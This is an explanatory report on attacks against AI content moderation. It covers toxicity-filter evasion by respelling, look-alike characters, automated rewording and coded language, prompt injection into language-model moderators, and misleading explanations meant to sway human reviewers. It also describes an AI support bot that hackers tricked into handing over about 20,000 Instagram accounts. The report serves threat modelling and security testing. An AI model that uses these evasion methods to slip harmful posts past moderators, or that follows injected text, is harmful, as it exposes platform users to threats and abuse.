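# Attacks on AI Content Moderation Through Crafted Posts and Misleading Explanations

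## How AI moderation with explanations works

Content moderation means checking what people post online against the platform's rules. Depending on the result, the platform removes the post, limits who sees it, suspends the account or does nothing. The first automated tools were lists of banned words and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known illegal images and videos. Platforms later added machine learning. According to EFF, an American digital-rights group, Facebook publicly described using it against extremist posts in 2017. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda material Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. Platforms automated more moderation when the 2020 pandemic cut the number of human moderators at work, and they kept that automation afterwards.

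Many platforms now use software to decide the clear cases and send some of the others to human reviewers. The software that scores posts for hate, threats, harassment and similar content is called a toxicity filter, and it may be a trained classifier or a language model. Some systems also produce an explanation of the decision, which a reviewer may read beside the post. In these systems, anyone who writes posts can attack either the decision or the explanation. An evasion attack changes a harmful post so that the filter passes it while people still understand it. An explanation attack causes the system to show a misleading reason, which may sway the reviewer even if the filter's decision stays the same.

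### From posting to appeal

Suppose someone replies to a photograph of a boxer, "He's going to get killed on Saturday and I've got a front-row seat." The words alone could be a threat, but under that photograph they are almost certainly a prediction about a fight.

An automated check runs when the reply is posted. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, the decision is simple in many cases because the post clearly breaks a rule or clearly does not. In other cases, the system passes the post to a human reviewer, which is called escalation.

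A filter that returns a score between 0 and 1 can sort posts using two thresholds. To use invented numbers, the operator might remove anything scoring 0.95 or more, leave up anything scoring 0.20 or less, and send the rest to human review. The boxing reply scores 0.6 because "killed" raises its score and little else in the sentence lowers it, so it goes to review. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) described the same approach without figures, saying that near-certain violations might be removed automatically and less certain ones went to people.

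Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then raised the confidence its systems needed before removing a post and, in some cases, required several layers of review. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that these changes halved mistakes in the United States, while the share of harmful content that users see stayed mostly unchanged. With a higher threshold, more harmful posts score below it and have to be caught another way.

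A post in the queue may still never reach a person. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, noted Meta's plan to use language models for a second opinion on some content. By the spring of 2025, Meta was also using them to remove posts from review queues when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rule. The boxing reply would probably leave the process here, once a model had considered the photograph. This automatic release is the best outcome for someone trying to keep a harmful post up, because no reviewer opens the case or has to be convinced by an explanation.

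Meta ranks the cases that remain in the queue by the severity of the possible harm, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) adds that automation routes each case to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. A reviewer then decides the case, and Meta uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. We can infer from this design that a reviewer who falls for a misleading explanation could pass the error on to later versions of the filter, so even a single wrong decision may matter.

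If the reply does come down, its author can appeal, though it is less clear who hears the appeal. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals against a disabled account. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that people whose Facebook or Instagram accounts Meta had deleted by mistake could often appeal only through more AI. Both reports can be true if software settles many appeals before a person sees them. Meta is not the only company that uses AI for appeals. Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* describes trust and safety teams, the staff who run moderation, using language models to manage appeals and draft notices to users.

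An appeal is also text that the user writes. A system similar to the appeals stage has already failed in real use. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, recounts how hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts belonging to other people. The bot handled account support and did not judge posts, so the incident is evidence about a related system, not about the filter.

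### Two kinds of automated moderator

The older kind of AI moderation uses a trained classifier. Human annotators read thousands of posts and label them according to written guidelines. Training then adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its output matches the labels as closely as possible, after which it can score new posts. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a study from the streaming company Spotify, point out that the classifier receives the policy only as a pattern in the labels. When the rules change, somebody has to relabel old examples, which is often impractical. However, because there are so many labels, individual annotators' misreadings tend to average out.

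The newer kind of AI moderator is a general language model that receives the written policy and the post together and returns a verdict, with a reason if the operator asks for one. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. But unlike human moderators, the model is sensitive to how the policy is presented. Palla and colleagues report that putting the same policy in bullet points instead of paragraphs, or altering its punctuation, can significantly change what the model returns. There are also no labelled examples to reduce these effects.

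The important difference for security is that a classifier can only score a post, while a language model receives the post in the same stream of text as its instructions and may treat words in it as further instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In practice, the two designs also mix. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of Financial Times reporting from June 2026, reports that Meta trains its moderation language models on human reviewers' past decisions, so the old labels still influence the new system.

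How well a language model does with only the written policy is now easier to judge. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, had two of the team label each one independently, and compared several models with the moderation system that Bluesky actually runs. That system is itself a mixture: an outside classifier service assigns labels such as nudity and self-harm, while human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. (On Bluesky, then, a threat label on the boxing reply would come from a person.)

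In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the annotators judged 2.7 percent, or about 27 posts, unsafe. Bluesky's system found roughly one in eight of these and flagged no harmless posts. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, found two thirds of them, about 18, but only 55 percent of its flags were correct, so it also flagged about 15 harmless posts. The model scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system 0.22 on F1, which combines the share of unsafe posts found with the share of flags that are correct. With only 27 unsafe posts in the sample, the exact figures could easily change in a second sample. The model would probably still score higher than Bluesky's system, since the models also found most of the unsafe posts in a separate set that Bluesky had left unlabelled. Fifteen false alarms per thousand posts would still add up to a very large number on a large platform, which is one reason to keep using thresholds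 and reviewers alongside the model.

When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed enforcement rules to the bare category names and definitions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 scores rose by up to a quarter. Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned for safety classification, scored 0.14, well below the 0.44 of the general model it is built on, and the full policy did not close the gap. A label such as "safety model" is therefore poor evidence that a model will follow a given platform's rules.

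None of this measured resistance to attack. These were ordinary posts, and nobody had written them to fool a language model.

### What a reviewer may see

The simplest information to show beside a post is the classifier's score, but it is easy to misread. A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of a violation only if someone has checked that about 80 percent of posts scoring near 0.8 break the rules. Without that check, the score can only be used to rank posts.

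Word highlights colour the words that contributed most to the decision. Software computes each word's contribution, which researchers call its attribution, from the model. Some methods remove each word in turn and record how far the score falls, while others trace the effect of small changes through the network. In the boxing reply, "killed" would probably be highlighted and "Saturday" would not.

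A rationale is a language model's written explanation of why a post does or does not break a rule. The model generates it one word at a time, like any other text. The rationale can therefore influence the verdict only if the model writes the rationale first, and even then it may not.

The system may also quote the policy rule that supposedly applies. Either the model picks the passage, or ordinary software looks it up from the category the model chose. Unlike the rationale, a quotation can be checked by a program against the text of the policy, though the program can't as easily check whether the rule played any part in the decision.

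It is publicly unknown whether Meta's reviewers read explanations from its language models. Meta's list of its reviewers' tools, last updated in November 2024, includes one that highlights slurs and dangerous organisations according to the region under review, and tooltips that define certain words and explain how to use them in a decision. This resembles word highlighting as a form of explanation, but the list does not connect it to a model's score, and a plain table of terms could produce it. Meta's two public descriptions of its new AI systems, both from March 2026, do not mention scores, rationales or quoted rules on the reviewer's screen. None of this shows what reviewers at TikTok, YouTube, Reddit or Discord see, so anyone assessing those systems has to get the answer from the operator. Explanations to users are a separate matter and carry their own legal duties. Meta's support assistant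 is meant to make it easier for people to see why a post was removed (Meta, 2026).

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a person, and faithful if it reflects what drove the model's decision. Explanations are often both, but they can be one without the other.

Suppose a language model passes the boxing reply with this rationale: "The comment is about an athlete's upcoming match, so the word 'killed' is figurative." Most reviewers would accept this. An engineer then replaces the photograph of the boxer with one of a local councillor and runs the same words again. If the model still passes the comment, with a new, equally plausible reason, then its decision did not depend on the athlete. It may have depended on the phrase "front-row seat", because people who wrote about seats in the model's training data were nearly always harmless. The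 first rationale was plausible but quite possibly unfaithful, and a reviewer who relied on it would wrongly believe that the system takes the target into account. The model would also pass a real threat to the councillor in the same words, and give a similarly reassuring rationale.

One swap of this kind does not prove that the explanation is unfaithful. The decision might have had two sufficient reasons, with only the athlete mentioned in the explanation. Removing the athlete would then change nothing, even though the athlete did count. Testers therefore make many changes and look for a pattern. The example does show that confirming an explanation is faithful takes an experiment on the model, not just a careful reading of the explanation.

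Quoted rules have the same weakness. Majumdar and colleagues asked their models for a short justification and supporting excerpts from Bluesky's policy, which they had divided into 177 rules. Google's Gemma 4 never cited half of them. Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 tended to cite the same rules when they gave a post the same label, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their citation counts. The correlation fell to 0.58 when their labels differed. In a typical disagreement, Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe and cited an exception. A reviewer shown either answer would see a genuine rule that fits the verdict. This pattern would be expected if the rules guided the decisions, but equally if the models reached a verdict first and then looked for a rule to match, and the study did not test which was happening.

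### Deployment in late 2026

Meta's shift to AI moderation is the best documented. In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps, once the systems consistently outperformed its current methods. It would also rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as large language models and named Accenture among the firms that had supplied moderators. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as whether to report something to the police. Meta said that in early results, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes.

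The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that AI had taken over about half of Meta's human review work. Hutchinson puts Meta's target at 90 percent of review tasks by the end of 2026, while The Decoder puts it at more than 90 percent for some types of content. According to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, Meta also cut 8,000 jobs in May, including some on its integrity teams, which deal with abuse of the platform.

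On 25 November the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees, which Harrison Dupré (2026) relays in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees described the transition as a "mess", with some teams disbanded and "skeleton teams" left to moderate. They complained that the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and takes down posts it should leave, and that users now find it harder to reach anyone who can correct a mistake. Meta rejected the criticism, stating that in the latest tests the new systems make on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and find 10 percent more actual violations.

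By those figures, the AI would make 87 mistakes where human reviewers would make 100, which is a real but modest improvement. The statement gives only an average, without a breakdown by language or type of rule, so it does not answer the complaint about languages other than English. It also does not specify whether the test included posts written to deceive the system, and the AI could have a lower average error rate on everyday posts but a high one on deceptive posts. The Decoder had already reported the same two figures in June. The staff are anonymous and describe only their own parts of a very large company, so their account and Meta's test results could both be accurate.

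Meta's regular statistics help only in part. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision", Meta's measure of over-enforcement, at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June, so eight or nine of every hundred actions were mistaken. Meta has also put its mistakes at less than 0.1 percent of all content, a far smaller figure because the total includes hundreds of billions of posts that Meta took no action on. Neither figure counts harmful posts that stayed up, which are what a successful evasion attack produces. To measure those, Meta uses labelled samples to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help with this measurement too. If the measuring model and the enforcing model have the same blind spots, a post that fools one may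 also be missing from the statistics. This risk is inferred from the arrangement, and Meta could test for it by having people label part of the sample without seeing the AI's answer.

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, responded to the March announcement within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users, but warned that AI still handles sarcasm and coded language poorly. They urged Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). On 1 October the Board opened a wider inquiry with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), which requests public comments on how systems should route posts and escalate them to people, how appeals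 should work, and how to test and audit the models. The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so its report may clarify some of what outsiders cannot now see. Its published questions cover transparency towards users but not what the reviewer sees.

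## What an attacker wants, can change and can see

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can change and what they can see. It also lists what the attacker cannot touch, so that testers know which attacks to try and readers know which attacks the results do not cover. Suppose someone posts the words of the boxing reply under a photograph of a local councillor, where they become a threat to kill the councillor on Saturday. A threat model for the post might read:

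The attacker has one ordinary account and wants the threat to stay visible until Saturday. They choose the words, the picture and the time of posting, but cannot change the model, its instructions or its thresholds. They can see only whether the post is still up, not the filter's score or the reviewer's screen. The attack succeeds if the post is visible on Saturday morning, even if a reviewer removes it later.

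Without the last sentence, if a reviewer removed the post on Sunday, two testers could disagree about whether the platform had caught it or failed.

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) define a threat model for AI judges, which decide whether a message or document is safe to pass on. The attacker controls only some of the material the judge reads and cannot change the judge's questions or thresholds. The model excludes theft of the judge's weights, attacks on its servers and account takeovers. It includes three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker may see only the decision, may also know the judge's questions, or may buy access to the same judge and test attacks in private. Li and colleagues treat knowing the questions as the realistic default because the vendor of the judge they mainly studied publishes a recommended list.

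A platform's published rules give every poster some of that knowledge. Private testing is harder if the platform built its own model, because the attacker needs a close substitute. If the platform uses a commercial judge, anyone may be able to rent it. The one Li and colleagues studied costs about four cents per million tokens (words or parts of words), so the price would deter almost nobody.

### Whitewashing and smearing

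Whitewashing makes harmful content appear acceptable so that it stays up, for instance by passing off the threat to the councillor as a joke. Smearing makes acceptable content appear harmful so that it comes down. For example, someone who dislikes the author of the original boxing reply could report it as a death threat. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these two terms for attacks on hate-speech moderation. Each needs its own test, because a filter that removed everything would stop all whitewashing but give no protection against smearing.

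An attack can also do damage without directly producing the wrong verdict, so Li and colleagues separate four goals. In evasion, the judge passes something it would otherwise have blocked. In misrouting, it picks the action the attacker wanted, which could mean sending a threat to the spam team. In a confident escape, the judge moves towards passing a harmful case and still reports high confidence, so a rule that escalates only doubtful cases does not catch it. The fourth goal is to push harmless cases into review until the queue fills up and reviewers have less attention for the harmful ones.

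A single success rate would hide these differences. If the filter allows the post threatening the councillor but has low confidence in that decision, a person may still review it, whereas if its confidence is high, probably nobody will until a user reports the post.

### Five levels of access

| Attacker | What they can change | What feedback they get |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poster | Their own posts | Whether a post stays up, and occasionally a score |
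| Person filing reports or appeals | The category and wording of a report, or the argument in an appeal | The outcome, sometimes with a reason |
| Group of accounts | Many posts, reports and appeals at once | Outcomes for many versions, which they can compare |
| Dishonest reviewer | Decisions and comments on the cases they handle | Any explanation on the review screen, and often the policy notes behind it |
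| Someone able to alter the explanation software | The explanations themselves | Potentially everything, including how reviewers respond |

The poster, the person filing reports or appeals, and the group of accounts are all input-only attackers. They can write text for the system to read but cannot directly change the model, its instructions or the reviewer's screen. Nearly everyone who attacks a platform has these limits, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments where the attacker has them too.

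The attacker in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) is an ordinary poster who uses normal accounts and knows nothing about the model's design, training data or decision rules. They see whether the platform judged a post safe or unsafe, and a confidence score if the platform reveals one. They can also ask friends or run a small survey to check whether people still understand an altered post. An evasion attack needs both kinds of feedback, because the post must pass the filter and still be readable.

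The same poster has much less information to guide an explanation attack. They do not see the explanation, and a post that stays up looks the same whether the filter passed it or a misled reviewer cleared it. The delay before a removal may indicate whether software or a person made the decision, because software usually acts faster, but it does not show what the reviewer read.

An attacker can also use reports and appeals. A defender can try to remove an instruction hidden in a post because it doesn't belong there, but an appeal is supposed to argue that the decision was wrong, so the system can't simply ignore its arguments. The platform may also give the person appealing a reason for the decision. If it writes that reason from the same rationale it shows reviewers, the attacker can see part of that rationale and adjust the next attempt.

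Using a group of accounts mainly gives an attacker more attempts. If a filter passes one in ten altered versions of a post, fifty accounts trying one version each will get about five past it, and the attacker can carry on even if the platform bans the other accounts. A group can also file enough reports to fill a review queue. If its members hide who runs the accounts or that they are connected, this is coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The platform may be able to detect the coordination even if each post looks harmless.

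A dishonest reviewer can clear a post in their own queue without an explanation attack. They become more dangerous if the model takes their comments into account. Lu and colleagues tested this by having language models label English posts as hateful or normal, then showing each model a fabricated reviewer comment that disagreed with the correct label and asking it to judge again. Some comments only contradicted the model, while others gave a misleading reason, proposed a different standard for what counts as hateful, or did both.

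On one set of posts, GPT-5.1 started at 84 percent accuracy and Gemini 2.5 at 85 percent. The comments that worked best against each model lowered GPT-5.1 to 63 percent and Gemini 2.5 to 44 percent. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how easily a reviewer could persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. Most of the models were also easier to push into flagging normal posts as hateful than into passing hateful ones. On a second set, comments combining a new standard with a misleading reason cut the average accuracy of four models by 70 percent on normal posts and by 23 percent on hateful ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was instead easier to push into passing hateful posts.

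Lu and colleagues tried to counter false comments by first showing two small models a comment that supported the correct label. Accuracy on hateful posts rose to about 99 percent, but on normal posts it stayed between 3 and 24 percent. The models had mostly shifted towards calling everything hateful, so the remedy helped against whitewashing but did almost nothing against smearing. These results cover models that reconsider a case after reading a reviewer's comment. They don't show that a user's appeal would sway a model as much, since it may give less weight to a user than to a reviewer.

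Because reviewers' decisions can train the next filter, a dishonest reviewer also has some influence over the training data. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, sorts attackers by whether they can change the input, the training data, the model or the whole system. Controlling the filter's explanations through its training data looks much harder than lowering its accuracy. Noppel describes a student project that controlled explanations in some settings by altering every batch of training data, but the attack failed on a different model of graphics card. One reviewer among thousands has far less control over the training data than that project had.

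An employee, a supplier or an intruder might be able to alter the explanation software. In Noppel's classification, control of the whole system is among the most powerful positions an attacker can hold. Such an attacker could use a biased model to make the decision and a fairer-looking model to produce the explanation, so that the reviewer sees no sign of bias and doesn't learn the real reasons for the decision.

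In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied an attacker who cannot change the question or the AI's answer but controls how the explanation presents that answer. The study's more than 200 participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations nearly as much as right answers with ordinary ones. This is evidence of how misleading explanations affect the people who read them, but the researchers generated the explanations themselves, so the study doesn't show whether an attacker who controls only the input could produce one. The paper lists prompt injection as a possible route, and a poster could attempt it, but it would have to be tested on a moderation system.

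### How the model, the reviewer and the truth can disagree

An explanation attack can succeed in more ways than an evasion attack, because the outcome also depends on the reasons shown and on what the reviewer already thinks. *Adversarial Attacks in Explainable Machine Learning* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2025) sorts the possibilities by comparing the model's label and reasons, the human's label and reasons, and the true label. In moderation, the true label is the one a careful reading of the rules would give. People may disagree about borderline posts, so testers have to settle on a label before the attack starts.

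Take the threat to the councillor again, and assume at first that a reviewer working alone would recognise it.

The model might label the post correctly but give bad reasons. Suppose it flags the threat but explains that "front-row seat" looks like illegal ticket sales. A reviewer who finds this absurd may decide the alert is a mistake and clear the post. Noppel calls this a prediction-preserving attack, because the label stays the same and only the explanation changes. A test that checks only labels would not detect it.

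The model might instead allow the threat and explain that "killed" is a figure of speech about a sporting event. The explanation then supports the mistake, which Vadillo and colleagues regard as the most direct extension of an ordinary evasion attack. If the explanation supported neither the model's label nor the correct one, the reviewer would be much more likely to notice a problem.

The model can also give the wrong label with an explanation that fits the right one. For example, it might label a threatening post harmless and explain that the author expects a named person to die on Saturday. Most reviewers would notice the contradiction. An attacker can avoid this by getting the model to give an ambiguous explanation, such as "the comment refers to an upcoming public event", which is true whether or not the post is a threat.

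The reviewer may start out wrong, for example by skimming the post, missing the photograph and taking the words for a joke about boxing. A working system would disagree, and the reviewer might look again. An attack that makes the model agree removes that prompt to look again. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the reviewer, who already believes the wrong answer. An experiment that counts how many people change their minds can easily miss this attack, because the reviewer gives the same answer before and after seeing the model's advice. To detect it, testers need to use posts that reviewers often get wrong unaided and compare how many of those errors remain with correct advice and with manipulated advice.

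Which of these attacks can work depends on what the reviewer knows. Vadillo and colleagues argue that almost any of them may succeed against someone with no expertise, but that an expert will notice a plainly wrong label or reason, leaving the attacker only ambiguous cases to exploit. Reviewers often fall between the two. One may know the policy on threats thoroughly but not the local slang in the post, so the explanation only has to be right about the policy to convince them. An expert with a few seconds per post may also not have time to use their expertise.

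Vadillo and colleagues also consider systems, such as mass content filtering, in which nobody can check each decision. Explanations have no practical use there, so the attacker only needs the system to assign the wrong label. Most platforms combine such a filter with human review, so how much an attacker gains by manipulating explanations depends on the share of decisions that people review.

### When an explanation attack pays

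A harmful post can stay up because the filter passes it or because a reviewer wrongly clears it. Let m be the share of harmful posts that the filter passes, e the share it escalates to reviewers, and c the share of those escalated posts that reviewers wrongly clear. Then:

**share of harmful posts that stay up = m + e × c**

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose m is 0.10, e is 0.20 and c is 0.15. Of every 100 harmful posts, the filter passes 10, removes 70 and sends 20 to reviewers, who wrongly clear 3. So 13 of the 100 stay up.

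If misleading explanations raise c to 0.35, reviewers clear 7 of the 20 posts and the total rises to 17 percent. That would be a large effect, but it is conceivable given the experiments on how people use AI advice.

Suppose instead that the attacker doesn't target the reviewers but finds an evasion attack that raises m to 0.30. The filter now stops only 70 posts. If it divides them between removal and review in the same proportion as before, about 16 reach reviewers, who clear 2 or 3, so about 32 percent of the harmful posts stay up.

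The explanation attack could not have matched that even if it had fooled reviewers every time, because only 20 posts reach them, which limits the total to 30 percent. An evasion attack only has to raise m from 10 to about 14 percent to equal the explanation attack's four-point gain. Evasion is also easier to improve, since an ordinary poster can see which posts stay up but not which explanations mislead reviewers. So evasion is the better attack for most people trying to keep a harmful post up.

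The calculation treats the two attacks as separate, although one crafted post might do both. With m at 0.30 and c at 0.35, about 35 percent of harmful posts stay up, only three points more than with evasion alone. Combining the attacks helps the attacker more if the crafted text cannot get a post past the filter but can get it sent to review instead of removed automatically. If 30 of the 70 removed posts went to review, e would be 0.50, and the same rise in c would take the total from 17.5 to 27.5 percent. A test should therefore record posts that move from removal to review, as Li and colleagues do, as well as those the filter passes.

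In general, an explanation attack raises the share of harmful posts that stay up by e times the rise in c, so it matters most where people review most of the cases. If the rules require a person to decide every case, m is 0 and e is 1. The same change in c then raises that share from 15 to 35 percent, and evading the filter gains nothing by itself. This applies to appeals against disabled accounts at Meta, which has promised that people make the final decision on them. A platform that responds to evasion by escalating more posts also moves towards this situation, so a defence that works against evasion makes explanation attacks more rewarding.

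Appeals can send many more posts to human reviewers. In the original example, 87 of every 100 harmful posts come down. If every author appealed and a person heard every appeal, each additional percentage point of wrongly granted appeals would restore 0.87 posts per 100 harmful posts, compared with 0.20 for an additional point in c. Real appeals will have a smaller effect because many authors never appeal and software may settle some cases.

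Reports also help with smearing, where the attacker wants harmless posts removed. Suppose the filter removes 1 percent of harmless posts and escalates 5 percent to reviewers, who wrongly remove 10 percent of those they see. In total, 1.5 percent of harmless posts are removed. A misleading explanation that triples the reviewers' error rate raises the total to only 2.5 percent. But someone who wants to silence a particular person can report all of that person's posts. If reviewers had to check every reported post the filter had left up, about 11 percent of the target's harmless posts would be removed without a misleading explanation, and about 31 percent with one.

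## Testing the toxicity filter against evasion

In the worked example, 10 of the 13 harmful posts that stayed up had passed the filter without any reviewer seeing them, so a security test should begin with the filter. The tester takes harmful posts that the filter normally catches, alters them and counts how many now pass. People also have to read the altered posts and confirm that the harm is still recognisable, because otherwise a post with its threat deleted would count as a successful attack.

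Documented attacks on toxicity filters alter spelling or characters, reword the post, use coded language, or arrange the text so that people can read it but the model can't. Some of the evidence comes from real platforms, but most comes from laboratories, where the attacker often gets more feedback than an ordinary poster would.

### Perspective, the first public target

Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw trained it on comments rated by panels of ten people and launched it in February 2017. That same month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) described an attack on it in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine phrases from Perspective's demonstration page, where the phrases scored between 79 and 91 percent. When they misspelled the offensive words or broke them up with punctuation and spaces,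 the scores fell to between 2 and 20 percent. They used only the public page and had no access to the model itself.

An alteration that worked on a word in one phrase usually worked on it in others, so an attacker could compile a reusable list. Perspective also rated harmless phrases as toxic. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to the same phrases, most of them became harmless, but the scores stayed between 65 and 84 percent. Both errors suggest that the score depended heavily on particular words. The test used only nine hand-picked phrases, so it shows that such attacks were easy but not how often they would succeed.

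*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) traces another kind of false alarm to the training data. Most of the training comments that named a race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to associate those words with toxicity. The paper credits Google with large improvements by 2020, but *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) found no significant improvement since the 2017 attack. Both can be right if Google reduced false alarms on ordinary comments without making the model much harder to attack.

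According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat the many experiments that used Perspective. A platform that replaces it with another filter will also have to test the new one from the beginning, because the old results are weak evidence about a different model.

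### Altered spelling and characters

Changing one letter of an insult can split it into tokens that rarely appear in insults in a language model's training data, though people still recognize the word easily.

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) documents filter evasion on a real platform, the online game service Roblox. In one exchange, the filter replaced a user's message with hash signs. The user then asked for the other person's name in two separate messages, with a symbol in place of one letter, and both messages appeared. Other users replaced letters with similar-looking digits. Asking for a name isn't toxic, but the exchange shows a user adapting to a filter's feedback within one conversation.

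The evidence on how much respelling hurts a filter comes from laboratories. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) altered comments from a public Jigsaw collection in nine ways. Six changed individual characters, and the other three used abbreviations or slang, or surrounded the comment with distracting or authoritative text. Nine existing detectors averaged between 55 and 65 percent accuracy on the altered comments, where guessing would give about 50. Perspective did best at 65 percent, down from about 87 percent on ordinary text.

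A filter trained on disguised text can still misclassify it. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a classifier trained on disguised Korean comments still got 27 percent of the sound-based respellings wrong. The error rate was 35 percent for comments with altered spacing and syllable structure, and 36 percent for comments with inserted symbols and emojis. A test that covers only look-alike letters would therefore miss some of the harder cases.

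Large general models are better at catching respelled posts. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* tested thirteen moderation systems against three older attack programs that change characters or words. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed only 5 to 10 percent of the altered posts, while ShieldGemma 2B, a small safety model from Google, missed 62 percent. GPT-4o also missed up to 11 percent of the unaltered posts, depending on the category, so the changes may have done almost nothing to help posts evade it.

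### Rewording

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, which rewords posts automatically, so there are no odd characters to clean up. A language model rewrites each part of the text, and a program splits the rewrites into small changes. The program then tries combinations of these changes, keeping the ones that lower the classifier's score most, until the verdict flips.

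Earlier methods sometimes sent thousands of versions of one text to the classifier, which a platform would probably notice. Przybyła and colleagues normally allowed 50 attempts per text, because they estimated that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. Within that limit, TREPAT changed the output of a classifier based on BERT, a widely used older language model, for 39 percent of short propaganda sentences, 44 percent of factual claims, 14 percent of Twitter threads and 19 percent of news articles. A rival method that replaces single words did nearly as well on the short sentences but never succeeded on the news articles, because it used up its 50 attempts too early. Two linguists compared how well samples of the successful rewrites preserved the original meaning. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's rewrite over the strongest rival method's in 64 to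 75 percent of cases.

TREPAT was tested on misinformation classifiers, and results may differ for a toxicity filter. After each attempt TREPAT received an exact score, such as 27 percent credible, while most posters see only whether their post stays up. The language models also tended to replace crude wording with euphemisms, which may matter little in a false news story but could make an insult no longer insulting.

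### Coded language and reusable patterns

Coded language replaces a forbidden expression with one that only the intended readers understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between being understood and avoiding detection. A widely known code is likely to end up in the filter's training data, but a secret one reaches few people. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, abbreviations and slang were among the hardest alterations to detect. All nine existing detectors scored between 50 and 58 percent on them, not much better than guessing.

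The best evidence from real use comes from *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. It includes only posts apparently written to evade moderation, with methods such as words that sound alike, split characters and coded expressions. The posts covered advertising that directs users elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography and spam. Seven large language models missed an average of 38 percent of them without further alteration. This can't be taken as a normal miss rate, because every post had already got past a filter.

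Jian and colleagues then sorted the posts into 229 groups by meaning and method of disguise. For each group, one language model wrote a rewriting strategy, applied it to every post and revised it over twelve rounds. A rewrite counted as a success only if the moderator passed it and another model judged the harm still recognisable. The average success rate reached 80 percent, with most of the gain in the early rounds. For abusive posts, the category closest to what a toxicity filter is meant to detect, the rate was 62 percent.

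The rewriting model could read the moderator's written reasons, which ordinary posters can't. A more realistic figure comes from a further test, in which Jian and colleagues took rewrites made against one moderator and gave them to another without further changes:

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Missed after rewriting against a different moderator | Missed after rewriting against this moderator |
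|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 49–53% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 50–53% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 53–55% | 73% |

An attacker with no feedback from the target gained roughly 14 to 21 percentage points. For a platform that keeps its model and reasons private, the middle column is the better guide. If an attacker can rent the same model and practise on it, as with the commercial judge in the previous section, the last column is closer.

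The attack's success also depends on which model rewrites the posts. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a smaller rewriting model succeeded 40 percent of the time, barely more than the 37 percent that Gemini missed without rewriting. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 12 percent of the time because it mostly refused, warned about the risk or removed the harm. A tester who uses a cautious model to write the attacks could easily mistake a weak filter for a secure one.

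Jian and colleagues call their success rate a conservative lower bound, because their automatic check rejected many rewrites that people still found harmful. But people also disagreed with the check on 16 percent of the rewrites it accepted, so the rate isn't strictly a lower bound. If the same error rates apply to the 80 percent average, the true rate is between about 67 and 82 percent, which is still very high.

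### Visual layout

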